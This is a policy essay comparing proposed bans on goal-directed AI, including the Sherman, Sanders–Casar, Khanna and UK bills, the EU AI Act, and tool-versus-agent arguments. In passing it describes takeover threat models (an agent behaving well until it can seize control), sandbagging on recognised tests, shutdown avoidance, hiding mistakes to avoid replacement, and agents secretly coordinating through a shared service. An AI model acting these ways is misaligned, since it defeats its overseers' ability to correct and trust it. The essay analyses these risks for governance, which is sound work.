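Brad Sherman, a Democratic US representative from California, has come closest to legislating on machine motivation. His AI Research and Threat Assessment Act would fund research into monitoring AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and into preventing them. His office's list of these traits ends with "otherwise establishing its own goals and objectives". That wording is very close to the ban on standing goals, but the bill would fund research without prohibiting anything.

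Sherman gave his reasons in a commencement speech at the University of California, Los Angeles. He doubted that anyone would pause AI research, because people will always argue that China would carry on. He also doubted that a capable system would stay sealed in a box, because somebody would betray humanity "in return for a good stock tip". If people will neither stop building such machines nor contain them, the remaining option is to control what the machines pursue. He wants a "small box" on top of the "big box" of AI, to watch it for ambition, survival instinct and self-direction.

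Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, tried to put the same idea into a legal definition. The amendment, dated 18 June, would widen a term in the bill to cover any AI process that "may possess" certain properties. These include "indicator properties of ambition", such as misalignment, recursive self-improvement, hacking and deception in pursuit of uncontrollable goals. Also listed are self-preservation as an instrumental strategy, shutdown avoidance and "instrumental goal presentation", where Sherman probably meant "preservation". A companion amendment on the House Rules Committee's site would only state Congress's opinion that the government should study such tendencies with the leading AI companies.

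The definition would make a poor ban. It treats hacking as an "indicator" of ambition, but hacking is a skill. A bank may use an automated penetration tester to break into its own network and report the weak points, and that program has no ambition. The words "may possess" are even looser, since nobody can rule out that a capable model has some tendency to avoid shutdown. The definition could also miss harmful systems. A video recommender that makes people miserable to keep them watching doesn't deceive anyone or resist anything, so it would be covered only if a court decided that it was "misaligned", a word the amendment doesn't define.

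The European Union's AI Act (2024), which is already in force, also mentions objectives. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "for explicit or implicit objectives, infers, from the input it receives" how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission explained that implicit objectives are ones nobody has stated but people can deduce from the system's behaviour, and that they may come from the training data.

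The Act uses this definition only to settle which systems it covers. Its prohibitions concern particular uses, such as social scoring. A ban on every system that meets the definition would outlaw spam filters, which infer from examples how to sort mail, and nearly all other AI. It would still permit the ten-line script that rebooks flights, because the Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The definition mainly depends on whether a system infers, and a program can have a standing goal whether or not it does.

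### Plans that reach far ahead

The scholarly proposal closest to a ban on motivation is *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period.

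Cohen and colleagues start with a very capable system that a developer has trained to maximise a reward. As long as people can withhold the reward, the system's best long-term plan may be to take that power away from them, and to behave well until it can. A system that plans only a few minutes ahead has much less reason to do this, because seizing control takes time and its benefits come later. They think the incentive applies to long-term planning agents in general, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them.

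They want a ban because they doubt that safety tests could work. If a test gives the agent no real chance to escape control, an agent that realises this has every reason to behave. If the test does give it a real chance, running the test is dangerous. This worry was largely theoretical in 2024 but has become more pressing now that models recognise so many of their evaluations.

The rule would need a minimum length for a "long" period and a threshold for "sufficiently capable". It would also cover systems that plan without acting. For example, it would outlaw a highly capable program that designs flood defences for the next fifty years and hands the plans to engineers, who check them and do all the building, even though that program is tool AI. Cohen and colleagues could reply that engineers who can't really check a plan are acting on the planner's behalf. That is a fair point about some plans,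 but engineers can check the design of a sea wall.

The word "designed" creates the opposite problem. A model that developed a long-term aim by accident during training might fall outside the rule, since nobody designed it to have one. A scaffold that prompts a short-sighted model each morning for the next step toward a conference a year away might also fall outside it, unless a court treated the scaffold and the model as a single algorithm.

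### The ability to seize control

The bills that have attracted the most attention would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their American bill, says the bill would ban any system that meets either of two tests. The first is that its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify it so that they did. The second is that it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

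The clause about disempowerment applies to any system that could carry out a plan to take over, whether or not it ever would. The mention of planning makes this look like a rule about motive, but the test is ability. The clause would ban a system that was able to take over even if it had no inclination to, and would not ban one that kept trying and failing.

The sponsors seem to have changed the other test. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" and does not mention matching it. The earlier wording could have outlawed products that millions of people use, because models already on sale arguably match people across a broad range of office work. Either wording would ban Bengio's Scientist AI if it became good enough, even though it would only answer questions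 and have no stake in what people did with the answers.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The capacity to deceive, though it sounds closer to motive, doesn't show that a system will escape control, since a poker program can deceive people by bluffing. The bill might also miss a trading agent that is good only at trading and keeps pursuing profit while it drains a pension fund.

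Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, before it had a number. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. Out-Law's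 *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes nearly identical wording from the bill as introduced.

Sobel's case for the bill was about motive. He told Parliament that a superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right", able to resist attempts to shut it down and "under no one's command". But the bill's definition would also cover a machine under someone's command. A cyberweapon that did nothing until an officer pressed a button would qualify if it could disable the police. The ban on superintelligence would bind the Crown, so the British army could not keep such a weapon. ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covered only systems able to "autonomously compromise national security", which would probably have exempted the officer's weapon.

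The draft also restricts improvements in four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, obtaining money and developing dangerous technology. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Bostrom argued that agents with many different goals would find money useful, but the draft's criterion is whether a system could obtain money by itself, regardless of whether it would try.

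If the bill were used as a ban on unwanted goals, it would not cover an agent that ruins a company without endangering the state. For example, an accounting agent that hides its mistakes so that nobody replaces it may never come near the bill's threshold.

The British government opposes the bill, and such bills rarely become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were still considering narrower measures against threats to national security. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament had scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. The Commons scheduled a separate debate on advanced AI for 19 November, when the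 Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Davies (2026) described it in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* as the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber.

### How much people leave to the machine

Some proposals draw the line according to how much control the model has. Mitchell and colleagues sort systems into five levels by how much of a program's course the model decides, and they would stop developers only at the highest level.

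| Level | What the model decides | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Writes a summary of fares for the program to display |
| Router | Which of two paths the program takes | Sends an email to refunds or to bookings |
| Tool call | Which tool to run and with what details | Runs a flight search with the right dates |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Searches, buys and rebooks, using functions its developers wrote |
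| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to deal with an airline its developers never considered |

They chose autonomy over agency partly because philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires, and AI systems aren't known to have either. Using autonomy avoids having to find a machine's motives. Their list of what agents can offer includes "proactivity", meaning how much a system does in pursuit of goals without a user directly telling it to. That is close to what the ban on standing goals would cover, but they don't use it as their boundary.

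Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy brings benefits as well as risks. An agent might help a blind person navigate busy staircases, and agents can help in more ways when they need less direction. They conclude that systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

Their boundary has become harder to apply since coding agents became common. The table of levels puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include a harmless assistant that writes a few lines to plot a chart. In their main argument, however, they object only to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", so they would allow the overnight coding agent if it stayed in a sealed workspace. Neither version would cover a multi-step agent that can only use functions its developers wrote, even if one of those functions can transfer unlimited amounts of money.

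Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would have governments block such systems but allow tools that lack at least one of the three. For example, he would allow a self-driving car that is skilful and acts on its own, because it only drives, and a broadly knowledgeable AI adviser, because people decide what to do with its advice.

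This protects most useful AI better than a ban on superintelligence would. LawZero's three pillars of agency are similar, but they include goal-directedness in place of Aguirre's generality. This difference matters in hard cases. Aguirre's rule would forbid a capable general assistant that reliably stopped whenever its owner asked, because it has all three features. The rule would allow an agent that was expert only at breaking into computers and spent months doing so unsupervised, although Aguirre would still regulate systems with two of the features.

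The British draft also has an autonomy clause that comes unusually close to addressing motive. It would make automated AI research a crime if the AI acts with "material autonomy", which means that it determines or materially influences the research's objectives, agenda, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved these before each major stage. Suppose a laboratory asks a system to make a model's answers shorter. If the system decides that better reasoning is a more worthwhile aim and starts training for that, the laboratory is breaking the law. If a researcher approves the new aim beforehand, the autonomy test no longer applies.

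Under another clause, ministers would have to require developers to ensure that training doesn't "reward or reinforce" behaviour that builds the four precursor skills. Bengio's condition is much stricter, since it rules out feedback from any effect of a model's predictions. The British clause would still let a developer reward a model for selling more holidays, as long as this didn't also improve one of those skills, such as manipulation.

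American legislators have proposed milder rules for agents. According to Common Dreams, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can use AI agents safely.

### Models that change themselves

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, would draw the line at self-improvement. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own "core objectives", containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until the government had set up safeguards and a new agency had approved the activity. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* on 29 September that Khanna planned to introduce the bill and had given the broadcaster CNBC a summary of it.

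Of these American and British bans, Khanna's comes closest to regulating motive, but it assumes that models have core objectives. A developer could legally give a model a reckless objective, as long as the model never changed it. This is a serious gap if, as Bostrom argued, agents tend to protect their existing goals. A model that behaved well during training to protect a bad goal would comply with the clause on objectives.

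The ban on self-improvement could also cover harmless programs. A spam filter might retrain itself every night and adjust its own training settings to learn faster the next night, which is a simple form of recursive self-improvement. A good definition could exempt the filter by referring to general abilities, but then the boundary would depend on capability again.

Another American bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only track self-improving AI. Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, says in a release from Rep. Whitesides's office that it would let NIST follow these capabilities as they develop. According to the release, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to control the pace of automated AI development.

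### The boundaries compared

The table treats the EU definition and Sherman's amendment as if each were a ban, which neither is.

| Proposal | Boundary | Closest reading of the ban | Wrongly caught | Wrongly missed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman's amendment | Signs of ambition, self-preservation or self-awareness | Standing goals, with some felt desires | A bank's penetration tester | A recommender that openly pursues viewing time | Offered June 2026 |
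| EU AI Act | Inferring outputs for explicit or implicit objectives | Any goal-directed behaviour | A spam filter | The ten-line rebooking script | In force since August 2024; definition applies since February 2025 |
| *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* | Capable long-term planning | Standing goals | A planner of flood defences | A model that acquired a long-term aim by accident | Academic proposal, 2024 |
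| Sanders–Casar bill | Broad human-level or greater ability, or the ability to disempower humanity | Any goal-directed behaviour, but only loosely | A highly capable system that only answers questions | A narrow trading agent that drains a pension fund | Unveiled September 2026 |
| UK bill | Ability to defeat the state's authorities | Acting without human approval, through its clause on AI research | A cyberweapon that acts only on an officer's order | An accounting agent that hides its mistakes | Introduced September 2026; government opposed |
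| Five levels of autonomy | Writing and running new code | Acting without human approval | An assistant that writes code to plot a chart | An agent with an unlimited payment function | Academic proposal, 2025 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Acting without human approval | A general assistant that reliably stops when asked | A specialised hacking agent | Proposal in an essay, 2025 |
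| Khanna's bill | Self-improvement, or changing its own objectives or controls | Standing goals | A self-tuning spam filter | A model that protects a bad goal | Planned September 2026 |

### Why legislators rarely choose motive

Sobel and Sanders both fear machines that act against people's wishes, yet the definitions in their bills would also cover obedient ones. One reason is that ability is easier to demonstrate than motivation. An inspector can test whether a model can break into a computer network by building one and asking the model to try. Finding out whose approval the o3 checkpoints were seeking took a far more elaborate experiment.

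Criminal law also needs a guilty person, and a machine's motives don't prove that its developer is guilty. Under the British draft, a developer commits an offence by deliberately trying to build a superintelligence or by recklessly ignoring the risk of building one. If the crime were instead to build a machine with a certain goal, many developers could truthfully say that they didn't know the goal was there.

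Rules about capability also cover people who misuse an obedient machine, such as a terrorist who uses one to design a virus. A rule about motive can't cover such misuse, because the machine may have no motives.

Politics probably matters too. A ban on superintelligence would take away something most voters have never used, and its sponsors can still promise the benefits of ordinary AI, as Casar did when he mentioned "medical breakthroughs". A ban on goal-directed systems would cover coding agents and other products people already pay for. Words such as "ambition" also make a bill sound like it is about conscious robots, even when the drafter means only behaviour.

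Supporters of a rule about motive can answer some of this by pointing out that ability can be hard to observe too. No inspector can let a system try to overthrow a government, so inspectors would have to infer that ability from smaller tests, and a model that recognised the tests might do badly on purpose. Capability rules may therefore depend on the same sort of indirect evidence as rules about motive, at least for the most dangerous abilities.

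The law also deals with dispositions by looking at outward signs. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 bans certain types of dog, which the authorities identify largely by their build. It also makes it an offence to let any dog be "dangerously out of control". Courts judge that by whether there was good reason to fear that the dog would injure someone, and they don't have to establish what it wanted. A law could treat an AI system that evades shutdown in the same way. The comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a dog, may behave better when it suspects that it is being tested.

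A ban on motivation would also permit more of what people want from AI. The Sanders–Casar bill might outlaw a system that could find treatments for cancer by answering researchers' questions, because of its ability alone. A ban on motivation would allow that system, however capable it became, if it really had no goals of its own.

The British clause on AI research could serve as a model for such a rule. Its test is whether a person specified or approved the objectives before each major stage. A company can record this, and a court can check it without examining the model's inner workings. A legislature could extend the requirement to other long-running work, such as managing investments or a power grid. The requirement would cover objectives that a system openly sets for itself but would do little about a hidden tendency like reward-seeking, because nobody can approve or reject an objective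 that never appears in a plan.

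## What is lost without goal-directed systems?

People would lose little from a ban on machine motivation if tool AI could do nearly everything they want from agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued that it probably could. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to work out how to give a future superintelligence good goals. He thought the institute had overlooked the simpler option of building a machine that makes plans and leaves people to carry them out.

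### Google Maps as a model for AI

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. A programmer who can separate the two steps can turn one kind of system into the other without losing any of the intelligence. Karnofsky also saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, since neither of its steps involves an instruction to maximise anything.

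He expected critics to say that a good planner needs fresh data, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool can report which data would help and why. Once people had seen that certain kinds of collection worked as intended, they could stop reviewing those. This is a sensible way to run such a system, but it could also gradually turn the tool into an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied the same year, partly with an argument about safety. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can check by hand that the protein will fold as predicted, so the person approving the plan would be taking it on trust.

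Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. The programs that consult us are the ones we notice. In other software, he argued, consulting a human usually costs too much or adds too little.

Events since then have partly supported each of them. The first widely used chat models were much closer to Karnofsky's tool than to an agent, and they proved useful for a very wide range of work. The separation he described also exists in today's systems, because a developer can have the scaffold display a model's purchase order instead of sending it. But developers had strong reasons to let the scaffold send such orders.

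### Why agents might be worth more

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents are worth more because they act without waiting for people, and that they also become more intelligent because they can choose what to compute, look up and try.

Suppose a model takes 10 minutes to plan a task and a person takes 10 minutes to read the plan and carry it out. A model twice as fast cuts the total from 20 minutes to 15, and an infinitely fast one cuts it only to 10. As the model gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and a company gains more by removing that person.

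Gwern defended the more surprising claim, the one about intelligence, by arguing that thinking involves choices just as acting does. A chess program that examined every move equally deeply would waste most of its time on moves nobody would play. It does better by looking further into the promising ones, so it has to keep deciding which calculation is most likely to help. Reinforcement learning can teach a system to make that decision just as it teaches a system to act.

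Karnofsky's tool also doesn't look up missing information. It takes its data as fixed, so if the data don't mention a strike at Lisbon airport, its travel plan will be wrong. A system that can search detects that it hasn't checked for strikes and looks for them.

A system can learn much faster if it chooses what to try. Suppose a program worked last month but fails today because of one of the 1,024 changes made since. An agent can test the version halfway through those changes, and the result shows which half contains the faulty change. Each further test halves the remaining changes, so ten tests are enough to find the faulty one. A system that has to learn from tests chosen at random usually needs to try both the last working version and the first broken one, which takes about 680 tests on average.

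This example also shows a weakness in Gwern's argument. A tool could print "test version 512 next" and let an engineer run the test. After ten such tests the engineer would have the same answer, so the tool would be slower but no less intelligent. The delay becomes serious only when a problem needs thousands of experiments. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to discuss a harder kind of problem. By his account, researchers needed three decades, and finally a specially written program, to solve every position in at most 20 moves. He argued that a machine that plans better than people do would have to invent and run such programs itself, and that having a person approve each run would slow it down a great deal.

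Choosing what to compute happens inside the machine, so there is nothing for a person to approve, and tool AI can do it freely. Requiring human approval for actions would slow a model down and prevent some experiments, but it would not affect this part of the model's intelligence, though a rule about training could remove it.

### What agents get done

Gwern was writing about systems that mostly did not exist yet. OpenAI now estimates how often its agents finish real research tasks without help. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), in October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but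 only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI's spending on coding agents is also evidence of their value. Its heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, though OpenAI presumably pays less than an outside customer would. The company also says people are still central to AI development. Its percentages measure how often agents can finish a task alone, which is only a rough guide to what would be lost under a ban, because an agent that had to ask for approval might finish the same task a few hours later.

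The results in mathematics are more dramatic. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days and found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many small slips. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's agents did something similar for that theorem in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years.

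Nobody could have approved Axiom's 43 million lines of Lean one by one. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need about 16 months. The project also fits Gwern's argument about intelligence, since an agent writing Lean can submit a proof, read the error message and try something else. A model that had to write all the lines without ever running the checker would almost certainly fail.

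But the agents didn't choose the goal, and they didn't start from nothing. Axiom gave them an initial blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have put online (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). Lean also did the checking that would otherwise have fallen to a human approver. The project therefore shows how much agents can achieve when people set the goal and a computer can check the result, but much useful work doesn't meet both conditions.

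METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by how long their tasks would take a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In the earlier version, the length of task that the best models could finish doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the update, models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests for AI systems and judged none of the designs useful.

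Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks exaggerate what agents do at work. He compared benchmark estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with equivalent figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an agent with a benchmark estimate of 33 hours would reliably handle only one hour of ordinary research. Some gap is expected because real tasks come with unclear instructions and half-documented code, but anyone relying on benchmarks alone would greatly overestimate how much useful work a ban would give up.

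The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, the top two models averaged 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of newer models the next month. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. That counts somewhat against Gwern's claim about intelligence, because an agent doesn't benefit from the freedom to try things unless it uses that freedom.

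These results suggest that a rule requiring a person's involvement would now sacrifice the least in work that depends on judgment, where somebody has to correct the agent's output anyway, and the most in long technical projects with automatic checks. The potential loss is also growing, because the share of work that agents finish alone roughly doubled at OpenAI in seven months.

Faster AI research is one of the largest benefits of goal-directed systems, but a doubtful one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. The estimate is hard to check because, as METR's *Independent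 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Supporters of a ban would hardly count slower AI research as a loss, since it would give people more time to learn how to control the results.

### What approval costs

A rule against acting without human approval could be nearly free or ruinous, depending on how often an agent has to ask. Suppose a coding agent has a job of 200 steps, each of which takes it one minute. Whenever it asks for approval, it waits ten minutes on average before someone looks. Reviewing one step takes two minutes, reviewing ten together takes five, and reviewing the finished result takes half an hour. The total time is

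n × a + (n / k) × (w + r),

where n is the number of steps, a is the agent's time per step, k is the number of steps between approvals, w is the wait and r is the time each review takes.

The last column of the table also accounts for mistakes, on the assumption that each step has a 1-in-200 chance of going wrong, the reviewer always notices, and the agent then repeats everything since the last approval.

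| What the person approves | Total time, no mistakes | Person's time, no mistakes | Average total time with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 43 h 20 min | 6 h 40 min | 43 h 33 min |
| Every tenth step | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 40 min | 8 h 46 min |
| Only the result | 4 h | 30 min | 10 h 54 min |
| Nothing | 3 h 20 min | None | 3 h 20 min, but wrong 63% of the time |

Approving every step makes the agent almost pointless. An engineer working alone at four minutes a step would finish the job in 13 hours and 20 minutes, less than a third of the time the supervised agent needs. Asking for approval only at every tenth step removes most of the delay. If the agent makes mistakes, this is also faster than checking only the result, because the agent repeats ten steps instead of 200. Some supervision can therefore save time, and a company might choose it without any law.

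The numbers make supervision look better than it is, because real reviewers go home and they miss mistakes, especially the fortieth time they look. If the agent starts at six in the evening, after the engineer has left, the version that needs approval every tenth step stops at ten past six and does nothing until morning, while the version that needs approval only for the result finishes the work that night.

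Result-only approval, by contrast, may come too late. If step 40 deletes a customer's records, the engineer finds out only after the job is finished. Suppose five of the 200 steps can't be undone, and the agent asks for approval before each of those and again at the end. With no mistakes, the job takes five hours, only an hour longer than with a single check. But somebody has to correctly identify those five steps in advance.

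By the same formula, approval hardly matters when the work itself is slow. In a chemistry laboratory where each experiment takes two days, a 12-minute approval adds less than half a percent to the time. But for split-second decisions, like those of a driverless car, requiring approval is the same as forbidding the action.

### Benefits that need only answers

Some of the most valuable uses of AI involve no action by the machine. AlphaFold, which Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists then decide which proteins to study and what experiments to run. DeepMind's weather model, GraphCast, forecasts the next ten days in under a minute. Lam and colleagues reported in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*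 (2023) that it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of their measures.

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, and GraphCast learned from decades of past weather. Neither was rewarded for what people did with its predictions. Both would be legal under every reading of the ban except perhaps a very broad version of the rule against goal-directed behaviour. A forecast helps only if someone acts on it, but a town with three days' warning of a storm has time to decide for itself whether to evacuate.

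Other benefits disappear if the machine can't act. An automated insulin pump reads blood sugar about every five minutes and adjusts the dose, even while its owner sleeps. If a person had to approve every adjustment, they would have to do so about 288 times a day. The pump also has a standing goal, which is to keep blood sugar near a target for as long as someone wears it. Most pumps follow fairly simple rules, so a law might not count them as AI, but a more capable pump that learned its owner's habits could easily fall under the ban.

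Many fields need both prediction and experiment. A model might suggest a molecule that blocks a virus, but people still have to make it and test it. Automated laboratories can run experiments around the clock, so a ban would slow research more there than in laboratories where staff already carry out each experiment. But clinical trials take years, and more autonomous machines wouldn't make patients respond to a drug sooner. Waiting for human permission would often add little to the delays that agents can't remove.

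### How the cost depends on the rule

A ban on felt desires would cost nothing today if present systems feel nothing, and the four other readings would all cost something.

The rule against standing goals would allow more than it might seem to, including the 200-step coding job, because a user sets the goal and the job ends. Axiom's agents would also have been legal if the law ignored the sub-goals they chose along the way. The rule would prohibit continuous work that nobody restarts, such as balancing a power grid, watching a bank's accounts for fraud or running the insulin pump. Companies could try to comply by having an employee renew the goal every morning, which would take a few seconds and might change nothing.

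Forbidding any goal-directed behaviour would sacrifice far more. It would outlaw the coding job, the formal proofs and every other use of agents, no matter how often the agent asked for approval. An inspector could even argue that the ban covers Google Maps, which Karnofsky chose as the model of a machine without goals, because the app picks routes to shorten the journey.

Under the approval rule, the losses would fall unevenly. In the example, reviewing every tenth step takes half as long as the agent's own work, so one full-time reviewer could keep up with two agents at most. A reviewer who checks only results could supervise six. A large company would lose only part of the benefit, because it can hire reviewers for the night shift and pass some of the cost on to customers. A plumber who uses an agent to answer enquiries while out on a job might lose all of it, because nobody is free to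 approve the agent's steps.

Disabled people could lose help that money doesn't easily replace, such as the assistance on busy staircases that Mitchell and colleagues describe for a blind person. Some workers would gain, because a rule requiring a person in every process would preserve paid jobs, although spending all day approving a machine's actions may be unrewarding. Firms that obeyed the ban would also be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not.

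People who only want answers would lose almost nothing under the approval rule, because they act on the answers themselves. But the rule against training that rewards effects on the world would hurt them. When a doctor asks a chat model about an unusual set of symptoms, the model will not treat the patient, but its developers probably trained it by reinforcement learning. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether a solution is right. A strict version of the training rule would not affect GraphCast and AlphaFold, but it would remove much of what makes current chat models good at hard questions.

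The training rule would also weaken agents. A developer could still put a purely predictive model in a scaffold and let it act, but the model would have had no practice at noticing or recovering from its own errors. The training rule therefore reduces ability more than the approval rule does, even though it doesn't stop any machine from acting alone.

Lawmakers could reduce the loss by exempting rewards for answers that a computer can check, such as proofs and working programs. That would preserve most of the gains in mathematics and code but help the doctor less, because few medical judgments can be checked automatically. It would also bring back part of the danger, since an automatic check rewarded the ticket-buyer for making free reservations. The rule that acts most directly on unintended goals therefore also removes the most ability, unless someone can build a system that reasons as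 well without being rewarded for it.

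## Can an AI without goals do the same work?

A ban on machine motivation would have far smaller drawbacks if an AI without goals could do most of the work that agents do. Bengio's Scientist AI is the most detailed design for such a system. If it works, it could replace today's chat models for people who only want answers. An agent's work also requires choosing actions and carrying them out, so Scientist AI could do that work only as part of an agent.

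### Oracles and bounded services

An "oracle" is a very capable AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One reason is that an oracle might want its predictions to come true. In a spring 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier researchers had expected to train oracles by rewarding accurate predictions. Such an oracle could gain by lying now if that helped it predict better later. It might persuade people to give it more computing power, or it might turn them against one another, because the world would be easier to predict if people had killed each other.

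Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested a remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price every day, and on one random day in a hundred a machine hides the forecast until the market closes. The developers score only the hidden forecasts. The oracle then can't improve its score by moving the market, because nobody sees the scored forecasts until trading ends. But this trains it to predict what happens when nobody sees its answer, which is little help to someone who wants to know what would happen if they took its advice.

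Drexler doubted that anyone needed a single superintelligent system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job. An aircraft maker might use one service to propose wing shapes, another to simulate the airflow and a third to estimate costs. Each service stops once it returns its result, and engineers decide what to build. Some services would help develop better services, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system improving itself.

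His open agency model (2023) applies the same idea to language models. Some models propose plans and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan, other systems carry out bounded parts of it, and still others monitor the results. The whole arrangement pursues a goal, much as a company does, but no single model controls it.

The parts may not stay separate, however. If Gwern is right that agents outperform tools, companies have a reason to join the services together and remove the people in between. The models might also coordinate by themselves. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which agents were supposed to work independently but left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The incident doesn't refute Drexler, because these agents had similar tasks.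 He would give his models different jobs and have some check the others. But anyone who relies on separate models to check each other has to show that the models can't communicate in secret.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

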